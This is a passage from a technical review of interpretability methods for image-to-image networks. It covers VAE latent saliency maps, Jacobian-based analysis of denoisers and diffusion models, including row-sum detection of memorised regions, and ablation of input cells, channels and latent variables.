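2. Compute a Gradient SHAP map for the mean of each latent variable.
3. Calculate the correlation between the maps of every pair of variables in a VAE and average over the pairs.
4. Check whether this average falls as β rises.

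If stronger disentanglement led each variable to use its own part of the image, the maps should overlap less at higher β. On MNIST, the overlap tended only weakly to fall as β rose, with a Spearman correlation of −0.15 (−1 would mean it always fell). On dSprites, the correlation was +0.43, so the maps tended to overlap more at higher β.

The maps were hard to interpret even for the VAEs with the least overlap. One variable in the MNIST model responded to one image but not to a similar one. In the dSprites model, a variable depended on the inside of a square in one image and only on its edges in another. In both models, several variables depended on the same part of an image.

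The explanation, as the white bar illustrates, is that an encoder can read both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that combining the variables' maps into one loses no interpretable information. That holds if the individual maps are unreadable, as they were here, but it would not hold for Attri-VAE's named variables.

The experiment also uses β as a proxy for disentanglement, but a higher β does not ensure that each variable encodes one property. In an example from *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026), a β-VAE split the hue of coloured shapes between two latent variables. They scored 0.67 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 means that a variable fully determines the hue. Changing β did not solve the problem, because hues form a circle and a single number cannot represent a circle without a break. Raising one of these variables from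 its lowest to its highest value always changed the colour from green or cyan to red or magenta, but it passed through yellow and orange in some images and through blue and purple in others. What the variable encoded therefore depended on the other latent variables, and a map for that variable alone would not show this. Rotation in dSprites is also circular, so some of the VAEs in the larger experiment may have had the same problem.

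### What the 2023 reproductions found

Several teams repeated these experiments in 2023. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* and Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”* both worked from the released code.

| Result | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Langezaal and colleagues | Pariza and colleagues |
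|---|---|---|---|
| Masking top-ranked features moves the code more than masking random ones | Yes, on all three datasets | Yes, but with different curves on CIFAR-10 | Yes for digits and heartbeats, no for CIFAR-10 |
| Correlation between maps from encoders with different tasks | 0.31 to 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Overlap of latent maps as β rises | Slightly lower on MNIST, higher on dSprites | Higher, except for TC-VAEs on MNIST | No strong decrease on MNIST |
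| VAE with the least overlap, MNIST | β-VAE, β = 10 | TC-VAE, β = 10 | β-VAE, β = 10 |
| VAE with the least overlap, dSprites | TC-VAE, β = 1 | β-VAE, β = 5 | TC-VAE, β = 1 |

The correlations between encoders are the most stable result. Langezaal and colleagues also computed them with integrated gradients and got 0.35 to 0.47 for the same four tasks. They took the higher average as a sign that integrated gradients is the better method, but maps from two encoders can agree and both be wrong.

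The masking result is less certain. When asked about CIFAR-10, the original researchers suggested that the SimCLR encoder's weights had differed. Pariza and colleagues also tried two new datasets, and the label-free maps beat the random order on Tiny ImageNet's photographs but not on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations.

Their figures for VAEs trained on MNIST also support the concern about black pixels. In a TC-VAE with β = 1, masking the top 5% of pixels caused only 2% of the shift that masking the whole image did. Masking the top 20% caused 56% of it, and masking more than 50% moved the code no further, presumably because only black pixels were left. The sharp early rise that the original study found for a denoising autoencoder did not occur here.

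The disentanglement experiment was noisy. Langezaal and colleagues got box plots that looked quite different from the original ones, and they doubted whether such plots could support a specific conclusion. They trained 5 VAEs per setting, as the released code did, although the original paper describes 20. The original researchers told them that VAEs are extremely unstable and that their random starting points are hard to control. The small decrease on MNIST may therefore be due to chance. The main negative result held up better, since neither team found that a higher β reliably separates the maps. *Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”* lists this among the results it could reproduce.

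Pariza and colleagues did find a way to separate the maps, which was to change the training. They added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels in the map:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

Here $\phi_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel at position $(i,j)$, and the full penalty sums this over the training images. With this term in the loss, the overlap on MNIST clearly fell as β rose, for all four penalty weights tested. In one model's maps for a handwritten six, one variable depended mainly on the bottom right of the digit and another on the top and left.

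They conclude that the maps can now identify each variable's role. The experiment shows that the variables use different regions, but it does not test whether each one encodes a recognisable property. They tried the penalty only on digits, although the problem of shared edges is most obvious in dSprites. It is also unclear how much the penalty worsens test loss, because their table lists exactly the same losses for β-VAEs and TC-VAEs at every setting, which suggests a copying error.

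### Maps from the decoder's side

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, examine what a latent variable does to the output. As in the tests of Attri-VAE, they change one latent variable at a time and decode the results, but they also compute the variance of every output cell. For small changes $\delta$ this is approximately

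$$s_{ij}^2 \approx \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial z_j}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

so the map shows the squared derivatives of the decoder, which encoder maps leave out.

Lang and colleagues also account for the instability of VAEs by training each model 10 times, or 5 times for the CelebA face photographs, and averaging the maps. The same property can end up in a different latent variable each time, so they first match variables from different runs by the similarity of their maps. They leave out variables that carry almost no information, because matching those would be arbitrary.

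Squaring the derivatives removes their signs, so these maps cannot distinguish the two variables of the four-cell model either. If both variables move through the same range, $z_1$ and $z_2$ change every output cell by the same amount. This also affects the index that Lang and colleagues use to summarise how well a code separates its variables. Its central part measures how little the maps $A_k$ and $A_j$ of different variables overlap:

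$$\frac{\sum_{k<j}\lVert\, |A_k| - |A_j|\, \rVert_1}{\sum_{k<j}\left(\lVert A_k\rVert_1 + \lVert A_j\rVert_1\right)}$$

The index is 0, the worst possible score, for $z_1$ and $z_2$, and 1, the best, for the rotated variables $u_1$ and $u_2$, even though the two models return the same output for every input. A code with one variable for a bar's position and one for its width would also score badly. The index agreed well with standard disentanglement scores on two simulated tabular datasets with known underlying factors. Images in which several properties share the same pixels, such as those in dSprites, would be a harder test.

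## What is gained by keeping the whole input-by-output map?

Keeping the whole map, called the Jacobian, lets one ask several questions about an output without first choosing a target score. It shows which inputs an output cell depends on, which outputs an input cell affects, and which image patterns the model keeps or discards. In some networks, every output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, with the Jacobian's entries as the weights. The Jacobian has millions of entries, too many to read one by one, so it is most useful when a specific question determines how to summarise it.

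A trained network also generally has a different Jacobian for every input, so a pattern found in one image may not hold for the next. By contrast, *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* considers idealised images that follow a normal distribution. In that case, the optimal denoiser has the same Jacobian for every input.

### Rows, columns and what they cost

Take a model with two cells that copies the first input and averages both inputs for its second output:

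$$y_1 = x_1, \quad y_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row, (0.5, 0.5), shows that $y_2$ depends equally on both inputs. The first column, (1, 0.5), shows that $x_1$ affects both outputs. Both rows add up to 1, because brightening both inputs by a small amount brightens each output by the same amount. The columns add up to 1.5 and 0.5, so $x_1$ has three times as much effect on the total brightness of the output as $x_2$.

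Software computes these quantities in two ways. A backward pass takes a set of weights $u$ for the output cells and returns $J^{\top}u$. A forward derivative takes a small change $v$ to the input and returns $Jv$, the resulting change in the output. One can also approximate $Jv$ by running the model with and without the change $v$ and subtracting the outputs.

| Quantity | What it shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
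| One row | Which inputs one output cell depends on | One backward pass |
| One column | Which outputs one input cell affects | One forward derivative |
| All row sums | How each output responds if every input rises equally | One forward derivative |
| All column sums | How the total output responds to each input | One backward pass |
| Diagonal | How each output responds to the input at its own position | Random probes, which give an estimate |
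| Largest singular values and their vectors | Which patterns the model passes on most strongly | Repeated forward derivatives and backward passes |

Columns of the map can reach far across an image. *Poppy* (2026) improves a network's estimates of surface normals, the directions in which the surfaces in a photograph face, by adjusting the input image until the estimates agree with measurements of polarised light. These adjustments corrected large-scale errors, but fine detail such as the ridges of a shell needed further adjustments to the output itself. This is expected if changing an input pixel affects the output well beyond that pixel's position.

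The diagonal is harder to compute than the row sums because each entry comes from a different row. The Hutchinson estimator gets around this with random vectors $v$ whose entries are 1 or −1, by multiplying $v$ and $Jv$ cell by cell:

$$v_i\,(Jv)_i = J_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,v_i v_j$$

The terms in the sum have random signs and cancel on average. For $y_2$ in the two-cell model, a single probe gives either 1 or 0, and the average over many probes is the correct value of 0.5.

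Singular vectors describe whole patterns instead of single cells. The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as

$$J = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

where $v_k$ is an input pattern, $u_k$ is an output pattern and the singular value $s_k$ is the strength of the link between them. Adding a little of $v_k$ to the input adds $s_k$ times as much of $u_k$ to the output. If $s_k$ is zero, a small change of that kind has no effect. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses the spread of the singular values to measure how many independent input patterns an encoder responds to.

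The four-cell autoencoder from earlier sections, which averages each pair of neighbours, has singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0. It keeps the brightness of each half and discards differences between neighbours, such as the pattern (1, −1, 0, 0). Because the first two singular values are equal, we can describe the kept patterns either as left and right brightness or as overall brightness and the contrast between the halves. Singular vectors that share a singular value are therefore as ambiguous as the latent variables in the previous section.

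### Networks without additive constants

The Jacobian normally describes only how the output would change if the input changed. *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) showed that in one class of networks it also describes how the network computed the output from the input.

Each layer of a typical convolutional network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants (also known as biases) and applies the rectifier. For any given image, the rectifier just multiplies each positive value by 1 and each negative value by 0. If $R$ is the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros, a network with two layers computes

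$$f(y) = W_2 R\,(W_1 y + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 R W_1}_{A_y}\,y + \underbrace{W_2 R b_1 + b_2}_{b_y}$$

Here $A_y$ is the Jacobian at the image $y$, and $b_y$ is the net bias, the combined effect of all the constants. Deeper networks have the same form. If the network has no constants, $b_y$ vanishes and each output pixel is literally a weighted sum of input pixels:

$$f(y)_i = \sum_j A_y(i,j)\,y_j$$

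The weights still depend on the image, because a different image can switch different units on or off.

To see what the constants do, suppose an output cell computes $\max(0, (y_1+y_2)/2 - 1)$ from the inputs 4 and 2. The output is 2 and both derivatives are 0.5, so the inputs weighted by their derivatives sum to 3. The difference of −1 comes from the constant and is not attributed to either input.

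Mohan and colleagues originally removed the constants because ordinary denoisers did badly at noise levels outside their training range, where the net bias grew sharply. Networks without constants did as well within that range and far better outside it, even at more than 10 times the noise they were trained on. Within the training range, an ordinary denoiser's net bias was small, so the weighted sum is a reasonable approximation for ordinary denoisers there too.

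### What the weights show

Mohan and colleagues plotted rows of the Jacobian as images for four types of network, including a U-Net. The weights in each row added up to 1, though some were negative, so each output pixel was a weighted local average. In smooth areas the average covered many pixels, but near an edge it covered only pixels on one side. When the noise increased, the networks averaged over larger areas but still not across edges.

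Like the denoising networks, the classical Wiener filter averages over a larger area when there is more noise, but it uses the same weights everywhere and blurs edges. Later hand-designed filters adapted their weights to the image. The Jacobian shows that the networks learned to do something similar from data.

Unlike individual rows, the singular value decomposition of the whole map showed that the networks approximately projected each noisy image onto a small set of patterns. For each of ten photographs of 40 by 40 pixels, most of the 1,600 singular values were close to zero, and the input and output patterns for the larger ones were nearly the same. These patterns resembled features of the photograph, while the discarded ones looked like random noise.

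To count the patterns that a network keeps, Mohan and colleagues defined an effective dimension:

$$d = \sum_k s_k^2$$

If the input contains noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel, the expected squared size of the noise left in the output is $\sigma^2 d$, where $d$ is the effective dimension. With $d = 100$, one sixteenth of the noise in a 1,600-pixel image would remain. On average, $d$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$, because the networks kept fewer patterns when there was more noise. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore roughly doubles the squared error, whereas it would quadruple the error of a denoiser that always kept the same patterns.

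The kept patterns contained almost all of the clean image, and more than 95% of the patterns kept at a high noise level were also kept at a lower one. A saliency map for a single pixel could not have shown either result.

### Patterns in diffusion models

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, applied this analysis to the denoisers inside diffusion models. They used networks without constants and treated the Jacobian as symmetric, which is approximately true of trained denoisers. Input and output patterns then coincide, and the network computes

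$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y, e_k\rangle\,e_k$$

The network measures how much of each pattern $e_k$ the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by $\lambda_k$, and adds the patterns together in the resulting amounts. In a U-Net trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. The network suppressed finer waves more strongly.

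For an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian also has a statistical meaning:

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]$$

The covariance on the right describes how much the clean image $x$ could still vary, given the noisy image $y$. An ideal denoiser passes on changes in a pattern if the clean image could plausibly contain more or less of it, and filters out changes already known to be implausible.

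To see whether the networks came close to this ideal, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained one on pictures of discs that differed in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser should keep only five patterns. The network kept these five but also let through waves in the background and around the edge of the disc, and it let through more of these extra patterns as the noise decreased. Its denoising was worse than the theoretical optimum, and the Jacobian showed which kinds of noise it had failed to remove.

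In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) built a denoiser whose Jacobian is exactly symmetric, so one backward pass gives both a row and the matching column. In one example, the Jacobian's three largest eigenvalues were between 2.0 and 2.7, so the network amplified small changes along the corresponding eigenvectors. Their network has no additive constants, but it uses a smooth activation function instead of the rectifier, so the proof that the output is a weighted sum does not apply to it.

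They also found a connection to saliency maps for classifiers. If a classifier and a denoiser share one model of noisy images and their classes, the gradient map for the log-probability of a class equals the difference between two denoised images, divided by $\sigma^2$. The first is the model's best estimate of the clean image given the class, and the second is its best estimate without the class. The gradient map therefore shows how the denoised image would change if the model were given the class.

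### Why an ordinary VAE allows only a local reading

An ordinary VAE has constants in its layers, so its Jacobian does not account for the whole output. Suppose a version of the four-cell autoencoder computes its first two outputs as

$$y_1 = y_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{4} + 1.5$$

For the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$ both outputs are 3, as before. The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now 0.25, so the weighted sum of the inputs is 1.5, and the other 1.5 comes from the constant. Similarly, a VAE trained on faces may store much of an average face in its constants, and no input pixel should get credit for that part.

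A constant term in a denoiser's output can be correct. For normally distributed images with mean $m$, the optimal denoiser in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* computes $m + J(x - m)$, which equals $Jx$ plus the constant $(I-J)\,m$. As the noise increases, $J$ shrinks towards zero and the output approaches the mean image, which is the best guess when the input contains almost no information.

Without constants, a VAE decoder built from weights and rectifiers turns a latent code of zeros into a black image, although the KL term places that code at the centre of the distribution, where one would expect a typical image. Subtracting the average image from the training data would help. The model would also have to avoid smooth activation functions, and sampling the latent code can make the relation inexact again.

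Without these changes, one can still use the Jacobian to predict the effect of a small change $\delta$:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

This shows what would happen if, for example, a pixel were slightly brighter, but it does not divide the existing output among the pixels. Small singular values still mark changes to the input that barely affect the output. Even for networks without constants, Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local", because a small change to the image can change the weights.

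### Extending the exact reading to transformers

Transformers contain operations that do not fit the derivation for rectifier networks. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, avoid this problem by leaving the network $g$ as it is and wrapping it in two simple steps. Before the network runs, they subtract the image's mean $\mu$ and divide by its standard deviation $s$. Afterwards they reverse both operations:

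$$f(y) = s\;g\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{s}\right) + \mu$$

Changing the contrast or brightness of the input now changes the output in exactly the same way. If $\mathbf 1$ is an image with the value 1 everywhere, then for any $a > 0$ and any $b$

$$f(ay + b\mathbf 1) = a\,f(y) + b\mathbf 1$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ (at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$) gives $Jy = f(y)$, so the output is exactly a weighted sum of the input pixels. Differentiating with respect to $b$ gives $J\mathbf 1 = \mathbf 1$, so the weights for each output pixel add up to 1. Mohan and colleagues observed this second property in their networks, but removing the constants does not guarantee it.

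Saied and Fleuret tested the wrapper on the transformer SwinIR after training it only on noise of strength 25. On an image with noise of strength 5, the unwrapped network spread its weights widely and blurred the picture, while the wrapped network's weights still followed the edges. The wrapper took no measurable extra time on a GPU. An earlier approach that rebuilt every layer of a convolutional network to get the same property took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. When the test noise matched the training noise, the wrapper lowered performance by less than 0.1 dB in most comparisons with an ordinary convolutional network.

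An exact weighted sum can still be misleading, because the wrapped network may contain constants of its own. Suppose $g$ ignores its input and always returns the stored pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. For the input $(3, 3, 1, 1)$, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the output is $(3, 1, 3, 1)$. The first two rows of the Jacobian are

$$(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

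They give the correct outputs of 3 and 1, and each adds up to 1. The model uses only the mean and contrast of the input, and the stripes come from memory, even though the first output cell appears to average the left half of the image and the second the right half.

### Averaging rows to find noise

Birnie and Ravasi (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Driven Mask Design for Self-Supervised Seismic Denoising*, used the Jacobian to decide how to train a second network. Clean seismic recordings are hard to obtain, so they first trained a U-Net to predict selected pixels of a noisy recording from the pixels around them. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the network cannot predict it and learns only the signal. But seismic noise often extends over many pixels, and the first network reproduced such noise almost perfectly.

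The remedy is to hide every nearby pixel that gives the noise away. To find these pixels, Birnie and Ravasi did the following:

1. Choose 1,000 random output pixels and compute their rows of the Jacobian.
2. Cut out a window of 31 by 31 pixels around each one.
3. Take absolute values and average the 1,000 windows into a single map.
4. Hide the positions with the highest values when training the second network.

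The average map matched the noise added to simulated recordings. When the noise was correlated over time at each sensor, for example, the map was brightest along that sensor's own recording. The procedure also worked well on recordings from a marine survey and a land survey, without any prior description of the noise.

The map combines the contributions of noise and signal, because the network uses nearby pixels to predict both. Birnie and Ravasi expected the signal's contribution to average out because the signal's direction varies from place to place. If it does not average out, the mask may hide pixels that the second network needs.

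Studies of diffusion models use similar averages. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) averaged the absolute values in the central pixel's row and, like Niedoba and colleagues, found that a smaller region influences that pixel at lower noise. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) compared standard training with masked training by averaging over 10,000 small photographs. With standard training, the central pixel depended on pixels across most of the image, while masked training produced stronger links to specific pixels.

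### Finding memorised regions with the diagonal

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce part of a training image, such as a product or a watermark, and invent the rest. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, tried to find the copied part from the diagonal of the Jacobian. If the model has memorised a region, it already knows what belongs there, so the clean image has almost no room to vary. By the covariance formula, the diagonal entries for that region should be close to zero. Their measure, the curvature of the log-probability, is large when the diagonal entry is small:

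$$h_i = \frac{1 - J_{ii}}{\sigma^2}$$

One test on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 used 16 random probes to estimate the map's diagonal. For a known set of partial copies, the score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area. The diagonal scored 0.586, while marking the whole image scored 0.560.

However, plain backgrounds also have small diagonal entries. If the prompt asks for a black background, the model can predict those pixels without having memorised anything. Kim and Lee therefore subtracted a second curvature map from the first. Computing the second map from the same model with an empty prompt raised the score to 0.899, and computing it from an earlier version of the model raised it to 0.921. An older attention-based method scored 0.751.

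These references are not always available. A model that takes no prompt cannot be run with an empty one, and developers seldom release earlier versions from the same training run. The method also detects only regions copied directly from training images, not memorised artistic styles or celebrity faces, which can affect the whole picture without fixing the values of particular pixels.

### Why row sums work better

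Mahajan and colleagues showed that one can separate memorised regions from plain backgrounds without a reference. Suppose a denoiser estimates a pixel in a uniform area by averaging 100 noisy pixels. Each gets a weight of 1/100, so the diagonal entry is 0.01 and the row sums to 1. If the model returns a stored value instead, every entry in the row is zero, and so is the sum. The row sum therefore distinguishes the two cases even though their diagonal entries are almost the same.

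| How the model produces the pixel | Diagonal entry | Row sum |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the input pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Averages 100 input pixels | 0.01 | 1 |
| Returns a stored value | 0 | 0 |

The row sum does not distinguish copying from averaging, so it cannot show where in the input a value came from. This is an advantage for finding memorised content, where the only question is whether the value came from the input at all.

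Their method, JaRS (short for Jacobian row sums), works on latent codes with $C$ channels. Its score for position $i$ measures how far the row sums fall below 1:

$$s(i) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1 - \sum_j J_{(c,i),(c,j)}\right)$$

The inner sum covers all positions $j$ in the same channel. One computes it by raising the whole channel by a tiny amount and recording how the output changes, which takes one forward derivative per channel. With four channels and two runs for each, this requires eight runs of the model and no backward pass. Kim and Lee's method takes as much computation as about 41 runs on Stable Diffusion. The difference in time is smaller than the difference in runs, because JaRS needs more precise arithmetic. Backward passes would give column sums, which can differ from the row sums in a trained network.

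The noise level matters too. For a uniform region of $N$ pixels, Mahajan and colleagues derive the row sum

$$g = \frac{N\alpha^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + N\alpha^2\tau^2}$$

and the diagonal entry $g/N$. Here $\alpha$ is the factor by which the diffusion process scales the clean image, and $\tau$ measures how uncertain the model is about the region's brightness before it sees the noisy image. Take $N = 100$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If $\tau = 1$, the row sum is 0.99. If the model has memorised the region and $\tau = 0.01$, the row sum is 0.01. When the noise falls to $\sigma = 0.01$, however, the row sum of the memorised region also rises to 0.99. Row sums therefore work best at intermediate noise levels.

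In Stable Diffusion 1.4, as in the smaller model described earlier, row sums were much lower where the model was copying, with a median of 0.41 inside the copied regions and 0.89 outside them. When Mahajan and colleagues summed the absolute values of the entries instead, discarding their signs, the sums varied more between ordinary pixels and separated them less well from memorised ones.

### How well JaRS finds copied regions

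Some ordinary images also contain areas with low row sums, such as plain studio backgrounds. A two-stage version, JaRS+, therefore first tests whether an image contains any memorised content. It compares the 90th percentile of the JaRS scores at one denoising step (step 5 of 50 for the Stable Diffusion models) with a threshold. If the value is below the threshold, JaRS+ marks nothing. Otherwise it returns the map from a later step.

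Mahajan and colleagues tested both versions on three text-to-image models and on a diffusion transformer that works without prompts. They trained the transformer themselves on 70,000 faces, after adding a watermark to 10% of them and including 20 images 100 extra times each. The scores measure overlap as before:

| Model | Test images | Best earlier method | JaRS | JaRS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Partial copies | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
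| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Partial copies and ordinary images | 0.950 | 0.619 | 0.975 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | All types | 0.945 | 0.637 | 0.940 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Partial copies | 0.948 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Partial copies and ordinary images | 0.887 | 0.571 | 0.989 |
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | Partial copies | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.929 |
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | All types | 0.951 | 0.612 | 0.849 |
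| Diffusion transformer | Watermarks | 0.439 | 0.836 | 0.638 |
| Diffusion transformer | Watermarks and ordinary images | 0.501 | 0.873 | 0.799 |
| Diffusion transformer | All types | 0.666 | 0.909 | 0.869 |

"All types" also includes copies of whole images. JaRS+ beat the earlier methods in seven of the ten settings. Its first stage was essential for the text-to-image models whenever the test included ordinary images, but it worsened results on the transformer. JaRS+ wrongly excluded some of the watermarked images because the watermark covered only about 4% of the image and hardly affected the 90th percentile.

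The rise from 0.666 to 0.869 on the transformer overstates the advantage of row sums, because Mahajan and colleagues chose the denoising steps for JaRS+ on a separate set of images but ran the earlier method near the end of the process, as Kim and Lee had intended. When they chose the earlier method's step in the same way, its score rose to 0.849, compared with 0.909 for JaRS without the first stage. When every method also had a tuned first stage, the scores were 0.872 and 0.928, and JaRS+ was best in eight of the ten settings. Much of the original gap therefore came from the choice of noise level. Choosing it also requires some labelled examples of memorised images, which Kim and Lee's method does not need on Stable Diffusion.

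Once the copied region is known, it can be replaced on its own. When an existing method that changes the prompt's internal representation was applied to the whole image, 20.5% of the images were still copies. When it was applied only inside the region found by JaRS, 9.0% were still copies, and a measure of visible change outside the region fell from 0.708 to 0.158.

However, JaRS would not work on every network. In Saied and Fleuret's wrapped networks, the weights for each output pixel always add up to 1, so the JaRS score for a single-channel image is zero everywhere, even for the network above that produces memorized stripes.

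## What does removing cells or channels show?

Ablation means removing part of the input or the network and measuring how the output changes. It needs no derivatives, and it measures the effect of a large change, whereas the Jacobian describes only small ones. Each removal changes a single score in a classifier but a whole image in an image-to-image model, so the immediate result is a difference image the size of the output.

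The four-cell autoencoder, which averages each pair of neighbours, turns $(4, 2, 1, 1)$ into $(3, 3, 1, 1)$. If we set the first input cell to 0, the output becomes $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. The size of the change is $(2, 2, 0, 0)$, so the first cell affects only the left half of the output. Every input cell has its own difference image, and together these images contain as many numbers as the Jacobian. To get a saliency map from them, we must reduce each image to a single number.

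### Choosing a distance

The simplest measure of the change is the squared error, which is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ for the first cell. If we measure the change only in the right half, the result is 0. A perceptual distance such as LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images, so it is usually less sensitive than squared error to a one-pixel shift in a texture.

The altered output can be compared with either the original output or the true image. Its distance from the original output measures how much the model relies on the removed part, while the rise in error relative to the true image measures how much that part helps. Suppose removing one variable moves a temperature forecast from 19 to 21 degrees, and the true value is 20. The forecast has changed by 2 degrees, but its error is still 1 degree.

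Some scores are unaffected by certain changes in the output. *Predicting the thermodynamics in the chromosphere from the translation of SDO data* (2026) examines a model that translates images of the Sun into maps of conditions in its atmosphere. The paper scores each input channel by how much it contributes to the correlation between the output and the true map. Correlation stays the same if every output value rises by the same amount, so a channel whose removal had only that effect would score zero.

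### Covering input cells

Covering cells is the occlusion method from the first section, which Fischer and colleagues applied to depth maps and Hu and colleagues to super-resolution. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested which design choices matter, using three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the image into segments, for example a 7 by 7 grid.
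2. Choose which segments to cover in each run.
3. Replace them with the average colour of the training images, fading out towards the edges.
4. Run the model.
5. Calculate a score for each segment from all the runs.

They rated each map by gradually covering the image, once from the least important pixels and once from the most important, and taking the difference between the average class scores. Maps made by covering one segment at a time scored 13.3%. Maps made by covering thousands of random combinations scored 24.0% to 25.8%, and the formula in step 5 made little difference. With only 50 combinations, the formula mattered more. Two of the four formulas scored 16.0% and the other two 6.8%. For an image-to-image model, step 5 also requires a distance.

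The replacement value also affects the result. If we replace the first cell of the four-cell model with the image average, 2, the output changes by $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, half as much as when we replace it with 0.

Zeros also raise the problem mentioned for grey squares in the first section, that the altered input is unlike the training images. There are several alternatives, each with its own weakness:

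- The average colour avoids extreme values but still leaves an unnaturally flat patch.
- A patch from another image has realistic content, but it may not fit its surroundings, and the result depends on which patch one happens to draw. Averaging over several patches takes more runs.
- An inpainting model can fill the gap to match its surroundings. If the surroundings largely determine what was there, however, the inpainting model restores the missing content, and the removal appears to have no effect.

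*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes how correlations between inputs affect attribution. Knowing one input changes what one should expect of the others, which changes how an attribution method divides the credit. Replacement values that preserve these correlations keep the input realistic, but they make it harder to separate the features the model uses from those that merely occur together with them in the data.

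### Removing an input channel

A weather or satellite model may take dozens of input channels, and users often want to know which physical variables matter before asking where they matter. Filling a whole channel with zeros would be a drastic change, so researchers usually shuffle its values instead. *A comparative study of convolutional neural network models for wind field downscaling* (2020) shuffled one variable at a time and recorded the relative rise in error. According to the paper, this ratio depends on the model. If shuffling a variable adds 0.1 to the error, the rise is 10% for a model with an error of 1.0 but 20% for a better model with an error of 0.5.

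*Super-resolution Probabilistic Rain Prediction from Satellite Data Using 3D U-Nets and EarthFormers* (2022) did the same for satellite bands. The bands that indicate the height and phase (water or ice) of cloud tops mattered most, while the one for water vapour in the upper troposphere had little effect on whether the model predicted rain.

A channel can be shuffled within an image or swapped between images. *Interpreting a Semantic Segmentation Model for Coastline Detection* (2024) shuffled the pixels within each image's band, which preserves the values but destroys every spatial pattern. *Sea ice detection using concurrent multispectral and synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2024) replaced the entire radar image with one from another date and place, so the pattern was realistic but did not match the optical image. It then subtracted the new ice map from the old one, pixel by pixel, to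 compare the changes under cloud with those under clear sky, which a single accuracy score could not show.

The effect can also depend on the forecast time. The rain model in *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) scored about 0.03 to 0.05 lower on the critical success index when it estimated current rainfall without geostationary satellite data. The index runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well predicted and observed rain coincide. The missing data made little difference at later forecast times, so an average over all times would have hidden the effect.

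### Removing a latent variable or latent channel

For the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$, the four-cell model has the latent code $(4, 2)$. Setting $z_2$ to 0 removes the contrast between the halves, giving the output $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. In the rotated latent space described earlier, setting $u_2$ to 0 gives $(3, 3, 0, 0)$, which blanks the right half and leaves the left unchanged. The two results differ only because of the choice of latent variables.

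Zero is a more natural replacement for latent variables than for pixels, because the KL term in a VAE centres the latent variables on zero. But the autoencoders inside image generators give that term a weight of only about one millionth, so zero may not be a typical value for their latents.

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), Roy, Misra and colleagues set one latent variable at a time to fixed values between −3 and 3 and averaged the squared change in the output. They trained six types of VAE on five datasets, three times each. On dSprites, the average effect of a latent variable was 8.2 in an ordinary VAE and 5.0 in a β-VAE. The β-VAE's stronger KL penalty had pushed some variables close to pure noise, and changing those variables had almost no effect.

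They also measured how concentrated the change is. If $p_k$ is the share of the squared change that falls on output cell $k$, the specificity is approximately

$$S = \frac{1}{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With logarithms to base 2, removing $z_2$ from the four-cell model spreads the change evenly over four cells, so $H = 2$ and $S = 0.5$. Removing $u_2$ changes only two cells, so $H = 1$ and $S = 1$. Specificity therefore depends on the choice of axes, as does the index of Lang and colleagues.

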